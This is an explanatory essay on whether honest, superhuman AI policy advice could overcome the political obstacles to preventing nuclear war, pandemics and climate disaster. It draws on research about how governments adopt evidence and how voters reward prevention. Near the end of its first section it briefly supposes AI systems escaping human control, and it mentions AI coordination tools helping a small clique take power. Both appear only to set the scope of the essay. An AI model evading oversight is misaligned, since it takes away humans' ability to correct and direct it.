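# Superhuman AI advice and the political obstacles to preventing catastrophes

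## What the claim says and which problems it concerns

Nuclear war, severe pandemics and extreme climate change are the standard examples of catastrophes that governments could make less likely or less damaging. Specialists have studied all three for decades and understand many of the measures that would help, but adoption lags far behind. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, although 179 countries have ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect until countries finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the medical products that come from them, which they now hope to do by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Carbon pricing, which charges emitters for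 each tonne of greenhouse gas, covers just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

The claim is that measures to prevent catastrophes stall mostly for reasons that no analysis removes. Voters give politicians little credit for disasters that never happen. The industries that would lose from a measure fight it harder than the wider public supports it. States leave the cost to each other, rivals suspect each other of cheating, a few people hold a veto, and a government that passes a good law may lack the staff to apply it. Each of these is a political obstacle, meaning that interests, rules or power, rather than missing knowledge, keep a measure known to work from being adopted or applied. Some people expect instead that an AI smarter than every economist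 and diplomat will end this kind of deadlock, either by finding a policy that humans have missed or by showing the harm of delay so clearly that nobody can go on delaying.

Real cases don't fit the definition neatly, because countries sometimes make progress despite political obstacles without any help from AI, and some objections are partly about facts. The test ban has no legal force, yet the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the world has largely kept to an informal one, and that only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports, however, that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to start testing again. The share of carbon dioxide emissions subject to a carbon price has risen from 7% in 2010 to 30%, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people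 across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. The Republican senators who opposed the test ban argued, among other things, that adversaries would cheat undetected, and better monitoring might answer that objection.

### Advice and authority

Superhuman AI advice means analysis, forecasts and policy designs better than the best human experts could produce, offered to people who remain free to ignore them. We assume here that the advice is also correct and honest. Today's AI systems do not meet that standard, but the assumption sets aside a separate dispute about AI errors and deception, and lets us test the hopeful view under the most favourable conditions. If perfect advice could not overcome an obstacle, flawed advice would be very unlikely to. We do not assume that people believe the advice. A minister may receive an accurate forecast and still doubt it because they distrust the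 company that built the AI.

Superhuman AI would give much better advice than a human expert, but advice changes what people know, not what they want or what the rules allow. Suppose a heating engineer correctly tells a landlord that the boiler will fail in January, what would fix the problem and how much that would cost. If the landlord plans to sell the house in December, the landlord will still leave the old boiler in place. A housing inspector may know far less about boilers but can order a new one, because the inspector has authority, the right to make a decision that binds the landlord.

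The line between the two is not always clear. What people want depends partly on what they believe, so the landlord may relent on learning that buyers always send a surveyor. People also don't always know what others will do. If each of two rival states would disarm if it were sure the other would too, they lack information that an exceptional adviser might help to supply.

Cheaper technology works in another way, because a lower price can change people's choices without changing what they want or the rules. Clean technologies are spreading because they increasingly make economic sense against fossil fuels, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026). But the commission says the world is still on course for about 2.5°C of warming, and it calls what remains "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". Falling prices have evidently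 helped the climate a great deal, though mostly in sectors where clean options were already close to paying for themselves.

### From knowledge to protection

A measure has to pass through four stages before it protects anyone. The first is diagnosis, in which somebody works out what the danger is and what would reduce it. A politician must then decide to spend money, time and reputation on the measure. Next, everyone with the power to block it must agree. Finally, officials, firms and the public must carry it out.

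A measure fails if any one stage fails, which limits how much a better diagnosis can help. If, to use invented numbers, there is an 80% chance of a good diagnosis, a 30% chance that a politician takes it up, a 30% chance that the veto-holders agree and a 50% chance that the government carries it out, the measure succeeds 3.6% of the time. Perfect diagnosis raises that to 4.5%, while doubling the chance of agreement raises it to 7.2%. This calculation assumes that a better diagnosis doesn't change the later chances. An optimist about AI should dispute that assumption, because AI might also advise politicians on how to win the vote, or negotiators on which bargain to offer.

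Explaining diagnosis takes no special vocabulary, and explaining the politician's decision takes little. For example, the chair of a residents' association might spend the year's budget on the roof before it leaks. The residents stay dry, so nobody thanks the chair, and a rival who promised new carpets wins the next vote.

Most of the theory concerns agreement. Some protective measures are public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, and which one person can use without leaving less for others. A lamp on a shared staircase is an example. A household free rides if it enjoys the light but leaves its neighbours to buy the bulbs. If every household does this, the stairs stay dark, even though each would have paid its share to have them lit. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each does better by leaving the effort to others.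 A distributional conflict is a dispute over who gains and who pays. Residents who argue over the bill for a new lift all accept that lifts work, but those on the ground floor don't want to pay for one. The pandemic talks involve a good deal of this kind of conflict. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported that the countries that would hand over pathogens want firm rights to the resulting products.

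A veto player is a person or body whose consent any change requires, such as a spouse who must co-sign before a couple can sell their house. The winset is the set of options that every veto player prefers to the status quo. For four friends choosing a restaurant, it consists of the places that all four like better than staying at home. A well-informed guide can point out such a place if they have overlooked it, but cannot find one if none exists. A supermajority rule requires a larger share of votes than a bare majority, which makes change harder. The US Senate, for example, needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty.

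People can get round such blocks. A side payment secures consent with money or some other benefit, as when upstairs residents cut the ground-floor residents' service charge to win their vote for the lift. A package deal trades across several issues, so a couple who disagree about both the holiday and the sofa can each decide the one they care about more. Both kinds of bargain often depend on a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because the person making it couldn't break it or would lose by doing so. For example, a tenant's deposit makes the promise to leave the flat undamaged credible.

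Execution, the last stage, depends on state capacity, which is a government's ability to use staff, money, data, law and public trust to carry out its decisions. A village with a speed limit but nobody to enforce it lacks this capacity, and drivers soon learn that they can ignore the limit.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim arose from a debate about charitable priorities. Donors and researchers trying to do the most good with limited money began to ask why anyone should still work on nuclear risk, disease or animal welfare if a vastly capable AI will soon solve those problems. The reply was that this prediction lacks a mechanism, and that anyone who makes it should explain what stands in the way of a solution and how more intelligence would remove that obstacle. Solving a problem often requires changes to laws, budgets and habits as well as invention. On this view, the problems that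 will take longest to solve are those that need social or legal change and those in which the opponents also benefit from AI. A coal company, for example, can use the same AI as its critics, whereas no lobby defends the malaria parasite.

Sceptics can reasonably ask how superhuman AI advice would overcome a particular political obstacle, but they should also explain why the obstacle would remain. Human negotiators' failure to solve a problem in thirty years does not prove that a much more capable adviser would also fail.

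In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, the extra output that one more unit of some input brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei argues that intelligence is an input like any other, and that for each task we should ask how much being smarter helps, and how soon. He lists several things that can limit its value, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems and the laws of physics. He also lists "constraints from humans", which include legal requirements, people's unwillingness to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight are two of his examples of technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held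 back.

Amodei still expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, even if they never disappear completely. He is particularly hopeful about distributing health measures, citing smallpox, and he thinks AI-assisted research could make cutting emissions so much cheaper that many of the objections would no longer apply. He is far less sure about peace, because human conflict is adversarial, AI can help both sides, and he sees no strong reason to think it will inherently favour peace. His forecast therefore varies too much by problem to be summarised as a single verdict on whether AI can overcome politics.

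*Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, Arena Magazine's January 2025 reply, challenges the weakest part of his case. It argues that AI will certainly have creative ideas for fixing American health care or defence procurement, but that humans have had such ideas for decades and what is lacking is political will. Whether AI can produce good ideas is a separate question from whether those ideas have any influence in the political process. This argument is persuasive for reforms that were designed years ago but never adopted. It is weaker where nobody has yet found terms that all sides could accept, because a new idea may be what is missing.

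Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the optimists and those who would defend existing institutions as they are. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them made a similar argument a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They complain that those who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore the bottlenecks, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example. This criticism is harsh, since Amodei lists bottlenecks in his essay.

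Kapoor and colleagues' advice to skeptics is more useful. Someone who hears that AI will cure most diseases may answer that clinical trials, not drug discovery, cause the delay. Kapoor and colleagues accept this answer but say the skeptic should also ask whether trials could become faster. The same goes for treaties and carbon taxes. Pointing to a veto or a hostile industry identifies where AI would have to help, but anyone who claims that it can't help still has to argue for that.

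### The case that AI would help

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the opposing case most directly, because many of the tools it describes are aimed at failures of cooperation as well as ignorance. Forecasting systems with long, public track records could give rival parties a shared expectation of what will happen if they do nothing. Negotiations often miss deals that would suit everyone, especially when time is short, there are many parties and each has secrets to protect. An AI could search a huge number of possible agreements, and might process each side's confidential information without revealing it to the others. In some disputes, all the decision-makers would accept a treaty if they could trust one another to keep it. AI could improve monitoring of compliance, or serve as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak what it sees. It could also help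 detect the spread of a dangerous virus early enough to contain it.

Some of these tools go beyond advice. Forethought suggests that sufficiently reliable AI systems could enforce certain treaty provisions, whereas people are free to ignore a forecast or a draft treaty. States would first have to agree to give AI systems that power, and this is the kind of agreement that is hard to get. The verification argument seems the strongest, since it concerns cases where the parties' interests already allow a deal and only doubt about compliance prevents it. Verification helps much less where one side would lose from the deal even if everyone complied. Forethought also concedes that better coordination tools could help a small clique take power or extort others, and that for some applications the main barrier to adoption will have nothing to do with AI technology.

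A lack of AI ability is not the obstacle in any of these cases. As of December 2026, AI systems have solved research problems in mathematics that human experts had failed to solve, and they do much of the work of skilled programmers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between such tasks, where success is easy to check, and long, open-ended ones. Most policy advice is of the open-ended kind, so a superhuman policy adviser is still partly hypothetical.

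The question matters most if AI becomes very powerful but voters, ministers, legislatures and treaty conferences still make the decisions. It does not arise if AI never gives better advice than human experts. If AI systems escape human control, or governments hand their decisions over to them, what those systems do is no longer advice. Amodei expects people to keep making the decisions at least in economic policy, which he thinks governments neither will nor should turn over to an AI. If people do keep making the decisions, the world would resemble the present with much better advisers, so how governments treat the good advice they already receive is evidence about how they would treat advice from AI.

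## How governments respond to better evidence

Officials already receive much correct and useful advice for free, and researchers have tracked what they do with it. The most careful studies concern small matters, such as the wording of a letter about an unpaid fine. These matters are far smaller than a test ban treaty, but they make political opposition easier to rule out as the reason a city ignores good evidence, because hardly anybody objects to a clearer letter.

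### Letters from city hall

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up on 73 experiments that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. In each randomised controlled trial, the city sent a new letter, email or text message to randomly chosen residents and compared their behaviour with that of the others. One trial tested whether a simpler notice about an overdue traffic fine led more people to pay within three months. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

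Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had used the new message after the trial ended. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%). How well the message had worked made surprisingly little difference. Cities kept 30% of the messages with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of the rest. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but this could be chance because there were so few trials.

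Whether the city had already been sending a similar message before the trial mattered far more. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 trials (67%) that revised an existing message, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) that introduced a new one. They even dropped two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. The gap in adoption rates was 55 points, much larger than the 11 points expected by the 118 people who forecast the results, most of them researchers.

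DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has a budget, a schedule and somebody who sends it, so changing the words is easy. A new letter needs somebody to arrange all of that, and if no manager makes it a priority, it doesn't go out. Printing and postage don't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for online messages. Better-run cities don't explain it either, because it also appears between trials within the same city. City staff agreed when the researchers asked what would help, putting priority from decision-makers first and rating stronger evidence and reminders as least useful.

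This is discouraging for anyone who expects better analysis alone to change policy. But evidence did affect decisions once a city had a routine way to use it. Cities adopted 90% of the revisions to existing messages that had a significant benefit, and 45% of the others. AI might also reduce the inertia by doing the staff work of setting up a new mailing, though a manager would still have to ask for it.

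The 27% figure could be too high or too low for larger measures. The cities had cleared legal and political objections before each trial began, which suggests that contested measures would be adopted less often. On the other hand, a mayor may give more attention to an epidemic than to a reminder letter, which could make adoption more likely.

### Mayors who could say yes

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found a more encouraging result in Brazil. At a national convention for mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When the researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the uninvited group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by about 10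 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 points. Averaged across everyone invited, including the majority who didn't attend, the effect was only about 4 points.

Lack of interest was evidently not the main problem. In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. Most then revised their beliefs, although about a quarter did not. They trusted larger studies more, but not by nearly enough. They gave a Colombian study less than twice the weight of a Jamaican one, although it had about eleven times as many participants.

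The American and Brazilian results don't contradict each other, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hjort and colleagues compared Brazilian mayors who had heard the evidence with mayors who mostly hadn't. DellaVigna and colleagues compared strong results with weak ones among American officials who had all received a report. Officials' first good evidence on a subject can change a decision even if stronger evidence would add little. Governments received their first good evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and climate change long ago.

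The measure was also easy to adopt in Brazil, because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial and a mayor has the power to order them. In the American cities, a department had to fit a new message into its routine. Existing routines may have mattered in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that, where municipalities already sent letters, the session persuaded about 42% of attending mayors to adopt the recommended wording, compared with 3% where they did not. They warn that this estimate is rough and that another explanation fits the data about as well.

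Governments' response to evidence also depends on who delivers it. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 5,678 Spanish municipalities, using the finding that a better Wikipedia page attracts tourists. Municipalities received this finding from a think tank or newspaper on their own side of politics, from one on the other side, or from a research institution with no obvious politics, while a control group received nothing. A politically aligned sender raised adoption by more than 65% relative to the control group, but an opposing sender had no detectable effect. Officials were equally willing to open the material whoever sent it. Distrust of the company behind an AI could similarly make governments less likely to follow its advice.

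Partisan officials can still respond to evidence, however. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, from Good Authority, describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States on four policies, including rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence raised their support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. The officials were only answering a survey, though, and their answers had no consequences for them.

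### Officials with AI advisers

Recent research on officials and AI offers little evidence yet on whether AI changes what governments adopt. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a field experiment in which participants using AI finished a document task in 34% less time than a control group, and evaluators rated their answers 17% higher. On a data task, the AI group's answers scored 12% lower, but AI has improved so much since then that this result may no longer hold. The document result suggests that officials can write better briefs with AI, though ministers can still ignore them.

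A more relevant trial is under way in Sri Lanka. In *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary*, De Silva and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether government officials use evidence more when given an AI platform for searching and asking questions about policy documents and evaluation reports. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the trial will include about 60 officials and measure their attitudes, reported practice and use of the platform. A sample that small can reliably detect only large effects, and those measures cannot show whether any policy changed.

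The evidence is thin even for human advice. Another 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry cites a review that found only 18 controlled evaluations of efforts to get evidence into policy, 6 of them at low risk of bias. An AI adviser could also do things that none of these interventions did, such as answering a mayor's objections for as long as the mayor liked or redesigning a proposal to fit next year's budget. So the trials with letters and briefings can't show how much such an adviser would achieve.

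### When a forecast changes the vote

Nobody loses much from a reminder letter, but many measures against catastrophes leave some people worse off. A correct forecast can turn these people against a measure by telling them that they will lose from it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) sets out the logic behind this. It explains why governments so often reject policies that would raise total income. This can happen even when voters are rational and unafraid of risk, as long as some of them can't tell beforehand whether they will win or lose.

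The idea works with simpler numbers than theirs. Take 100 voters who decide by majority, each supporting a reform only if they expect to gain from it. The reform would give 51 voters 5 each and cost the other 49 voters 1 each, for a net gain of 206. Suppose that 49 of the winners already know they will win, perhaps because they work in an industry bound to grow. The remaining 51 voters know only that two of them will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1. Each therefore expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1) ÷ 51, a loss of about 0.76. All 51 vote no and the reform fails, although a majority would have gained. If a forecast named every winner, the other two winners would also vote yes, and the reform would pass with 51 votes.

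Now suppose that 49 people would gain 5 each and 51 would lose 1 each. The reform still brings a net gain, of 194. If nobody knows who the winners are, each voter expects to gain 1.94 and all 100 vote yes. If a forecast identifies the losers before the vote, 51 people vote no and the reform fails.

| Reform | What voters know beforehand | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 51 gain 5, 49 lose 1 | Only how many will win | 100 to 0 |
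| 51 gain 5, 49 lose 1 | Also the names of 49 winners | 49 to 51 |
| 51 gain 5, 49 lose 1 | Everyone's result | 51 to 49 |
| 49 gain 5, 51 lose 1 | Only how many will win | 100 to 0 |
| 49 gain 5, 51 lose 1 | Everyone's result | 49 to 51 |

Better analysis can therefore create support or destroy it, and in the first reform it does both. When nobody knows who will gain or lose, everyone expects to gain 2.06 and votes for the reform. With partial knowledge it fails, and with full knowledge it passes by 51 votes to 49. In the simplest example in Ciccone (2001), a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*, all voters are equally uncertain, and uncertainty blocks only policies that would lower total income.

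Once a perfect forecast tells each voter whether they will gain or lose from a policy, the vote depends on how many people gain or lose, not on how much. This could undermine flood defence. A country might agree to share the cost of sea walls while every town fears it could be next, then stop agreeing once an AI has correctly identified the few towns that will flood. States might likewise find it easier to sign a treaty before each knows what it will pay. A government would also struggle to keep such a forecast secret if every voter could ask an AI for it.

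Fernandez and Rodrik think that uncertainty favours the status quo over time. Voters can repeal a reform that disappoints most of them, but if they reject a reform, nobody learns who would have gained. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender. This is a good argument for AI forecasts, which could show business owners in advance that they would gain from a reform. But the owners would have to believe the forecast, and voters who are correctly told that they would gain from a carbon tax often don't believe it.

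Ciccone doubts that the bias towards the status quo is general, because once a reform is in force, some people move into the industries it favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known their own prospects at the start. If so, a forecast that identifies the losers does most damage before the first vote. The government could also use the forecast to help repair that damage by compensating those people. In the second reform, the winners gain 245 in total, which is more than enough to cover the losers' total loss of 51. Fernandez and Rodrik leave such payments out of their model because economists usually assume that governments can't make them without distorting the economy.

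### The warning from Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals practised their response to an imaginary flu pandemic. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would immediately need more than $10 billion in new funding for vaccines and other medical supplies. The country could not make enough vaccines, masks or syringes for itself, or count on importing them during a pandemic.

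Covid-19 arrived within months, and hospitals ran short of masks. The administration had taken little action on many of the exercise's lessons, according to a New York Times report relayed by HuffPost. The warning was about flu, not a coronavirus, but the shortages it described were real. A government can evidently have an accurate diagnosis from its own staff and still be unprepared. HHS could not close the largest gaps alone because it needed money from Congress and authority over other departments, whereas the Brazilian mayors could order the letters themselves.

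Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears, because the government had so little time to act on it. HHS drafted its report in October 2019 and finished it in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading in China. No government could have built a mask industry in between. Part of the problem was years old, since HHS wrote that the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had already shown the need to prepare for emergencies not led by the federal disaster agency. But people remember Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed, and they would pay much less attention to an exercise whose lessons a government quietly adopted.

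The exercise described what would go wrong in a pandemic but did not predict that one was coming, so it gave Congress no particular reason to find $10 billion that winter. A trusted forecast of a pandemic within months might have been such a reason, but we can't tell from this case whether Congress would have acted on it.

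## Why preventing a pandemic earns politicians little credit

If Congress had approved the $10 billion in 2019, its members would have had to defend spending that much on a disease nobody had caught. Taxpayers have to pay for preparations such as mask stockpiles, laboratories and spare vaccine factories before a pandemic starts. The benefit is an outbreak that stays small or never happens, so voters don't see it. Severe pandemics are also rare, so the next one will probably come after the politicians who funded the preparations have left office.

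Prevention that works can look like a mistake. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a warning, the less credit the person who gave it gets afterwards. One critic of his work cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as an example of predictions that never came true. The disaster was avoided partly because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

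A very good investment in preventing pandemics can lose votes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a president can spend $10 billion on measures that last 20 years and would cut the damage from any pandemic in that time by $100 billion. If the chance of a pandemic is 2% a year, the country can expect 0.4 pandemics over the 20 years, so the measures save $40 billion on average, or $4 for every $1 spent.

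The president's party loses one percentage point at the next election because of the spending. If a pandemic arrives within the four-year term and the country copes well, voters reward the party with five points. If the first pandemic comes later, successors get nine-tenths of the credit, and the president who approved the spending gets only half a point.

| What happens | Probability | Effect on the vote (points) | Average effect (points) |
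|---|---|---|---|
| The president pays for the measures | Certain | −1 | −1.00 |
| A pandemic comes within the term | 7.8% | +5 | +0.39 |
| The first pandemic comes in the next 16 years | 25.5% | +0.5 | +0.13 |
| No pandemic comes in 20 years | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.48 |

On average, the president loses about half a point by doing something that returns four times its cost. The loss could be larger than in this example, because voters can reward a president only for handling a pandemic they notice, and measures that stopped an outbreak at its source might earn no credit.

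### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American spending on natural disasters. Using federal spending data and election results for about 3,000 counties, they tracked how each county's vote for the president's party changed over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for national swings. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

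Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero, and even the top of its 95% confidence interval was less than a fifth of the estimate for relief.

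Preparedness was still good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The long-run estimate is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. An additional dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, because officials tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Even $3 is a good return, yet the government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

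Their results cast some doubt on the idea that presidents go unrewarded because their successors take the credit, since voters ignored even projects that a president started and finished within a single term. This test isn't decisive, though, because a flood wall finished within a term may not face a serious flood for decades. The results showed more clearly that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, and nearly all pandemic preparedness serves shared needs.

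Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising spending on relief, although respondents were told that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Respondents again put prevention first in a follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent.

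Supporting an imaginary governor commits people to nothing, but they also vote for prevention in real life. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums referred by legislatures. Eleven cases are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but they show that voters will often pay for it.

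Both studies could be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, and voters in a referendum see the flood defence on the ballot paper. But when a county received a federal drainage grant, the people living there may never have known about it.

In the late 1990s, one American programme did make prevention visible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and community leaders to prepare for disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in the counties covered by the programme than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other explanations. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake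 near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the damage from that earthquake.

### Why honest politicians may hold back

Voters can also have a sensible reason to be suspicious of spending on prevention. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which voters are fully rational but can't see politicians' motives. These voters know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

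A much simpler example shows how this could happen. Suppose 80% of mayors are honest and 20% are corrupt, and half of all towns need a flood wall. Honest mayors build a wall only if the town needs one, while corrupt mayors always build one and take a cut of the contract. Voters can't tell whether their town needs a wall. Out of 100 mayors, 40 honest ones and 20 corrupt ones will build, so a mayor who builds has a one in three chance of being corrupt. An untested challenger has only a one in five chance, so voters do better to choose the challenger. An honest mayor who foresees this may leave a necessary wall unbuilt, even if they want to stay in office only to keep a corrupt successor out. Disaster relief arouses less suspicion because everyone can see the damage it pays to repair.

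Andrews, Delton and Kline's *Who Do You Trust?* (2023) used a game in which players acting as citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, while players acting as leaders knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that citizens trusted leaders less and contributed less when leaders profited from overpayment. This suspicion may be weaker outside the laboratory, since Gilens and colleagues' respondents didn't find the risk of misspent money a very persuasive reason to prefer relief to prevention.

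### Panic and neglect

Health experts often describe pandemic funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily after an outbreak and lose interest as memories fade. Flood defence in New Orleans followed the same course. After Hurricane Betsy struck in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Good Authority reports that in late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by 2008 only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The real decline was probably smaller, because the second figure counts only first choices.

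Pandemic funding since Covid-19 has been similar. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in 2022 to help countries prepare. By late 2025 the fund still lacked secure long-term money, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20*. The G20 expert panel called for at least $15 billion a year in international funding, and for each country to spend at least 0.1 to 0.2% of its GDP on preparedness. It estimated that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. Spending $15 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented just over 2% of those losses.

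The United States has also cut research. In August 2025, HHS announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus unusually quickly, which makes them valuable in a pandemic. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that the vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a view that many vaccine scientists reject. Fading memories of the last pandemic don't explain this cut.

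Funding had not recovered by 2026. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) warned that investment had not kept pace with the rising risk of pandemics, while development aid was falling to levels last seen in 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries affected by a recent outbreak, compared with 17 months for Covid-19 vaccines. The WHO and the World Bank created the board in 2018, and its mandate ends this year.

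In September 2026, the United States and the European Union declined to join a United Nations declaration on pandemics, although it was not legally binding (deHahn, *What about pandemic preparedness?*, 2026). The General Assembly adopted it in October by an overwhelming majority (allAfrica, *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration*, 2026). Supporting a declaration like this commits nobody to spend anything, so the votes are little evidence of who will pay. The Independent Panel concluded in *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025) that an earlier declaration, in 2023, had brought "not enough material progress".

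Governments do guard against some dangers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see whenever they fly. In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell (2025) argues that governments prepare for natural hazards when the ruling elite has a motive and the state is capable. Past disasters can help supply the motive.

Tabarrok suggests using the panic to fund preparedness through the years of neglect. Under his proposal for a pandemic trust fund, which Econlib quotes, the government would make one large purchase of safe long-term bonds and reserve the income for preparedness. Politicians would need to vote for it only once, while voters were still frightened. A later legislature could still raid the fund, but it would have to do so openly instead of quietly leaving preparedness out of the next budget.

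### What AI could change

AI could help most directly by showing voters the harm that a measure prevented. After health officials contained an outbreak, a trusted AI could estimate how many people would otherwise have died and explain its reasoning to anyone who asked. Partial credit from voters could be enough to make a difference. The president in the example above would roughly break even if voters gave the party half a point for lowering the risk during a term without a pandemic, a tenth of what they would give for handling a real one. Healy and Malhotra likewise calculated that if the political incentive for preparedness were even one-eighth as strong as the incentive for relief, preparedness spending could rise by about $1 a person, bringing the country a net benefit of about $4 billion.

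Voters would still have to notice the estimate and believe it. Gilens and colleagues showed their respondents the governors' records, but few people would think to ask an AI about an outbreak that never made the news. Nobody can count deaths that did not happen, so a rival could always say the danger was exaggerated. An AI with a long record of accurate forecasts would be harder to dismiss. It could also cite a neighbouring country that had failed to contain the same virus, though the rival could reply that the two countries were different.

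Forecasts could also change politicians' decisions without changing how voters give credit. If the president in the example learned that the risk had risen to 20% a year, the chance of a pandemic within the term would be 59%. The measures would then gain the president about three points on average and lose one. AI might provide such warnings, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board sees potential in using it to monitor pandemic threats. In most terms, however, an accurate forecaster would report that the risk was low, giving the president even less reason to spend. That is a serious drawback, because a country has to start building laboratories and vaccine factories years before it needs them.

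AI advice looks more promising against the suspicion that Gailmard and Patty describe, because it comes from what voters don't know. Suppose voters could rely on an AI to tell them whether their town needed a flood wall. Honest and corrupt mayors would both build necessary walls, so building one would no longer make a mayor look worse than the challenger. Only corrupt mayors would build unnecessary walls, and voters would know to vote those mayors out. But voters would have little reason to trust an AI the mayor had chosen, and a corrupt mayor could still overcharge for a wall the town needed.

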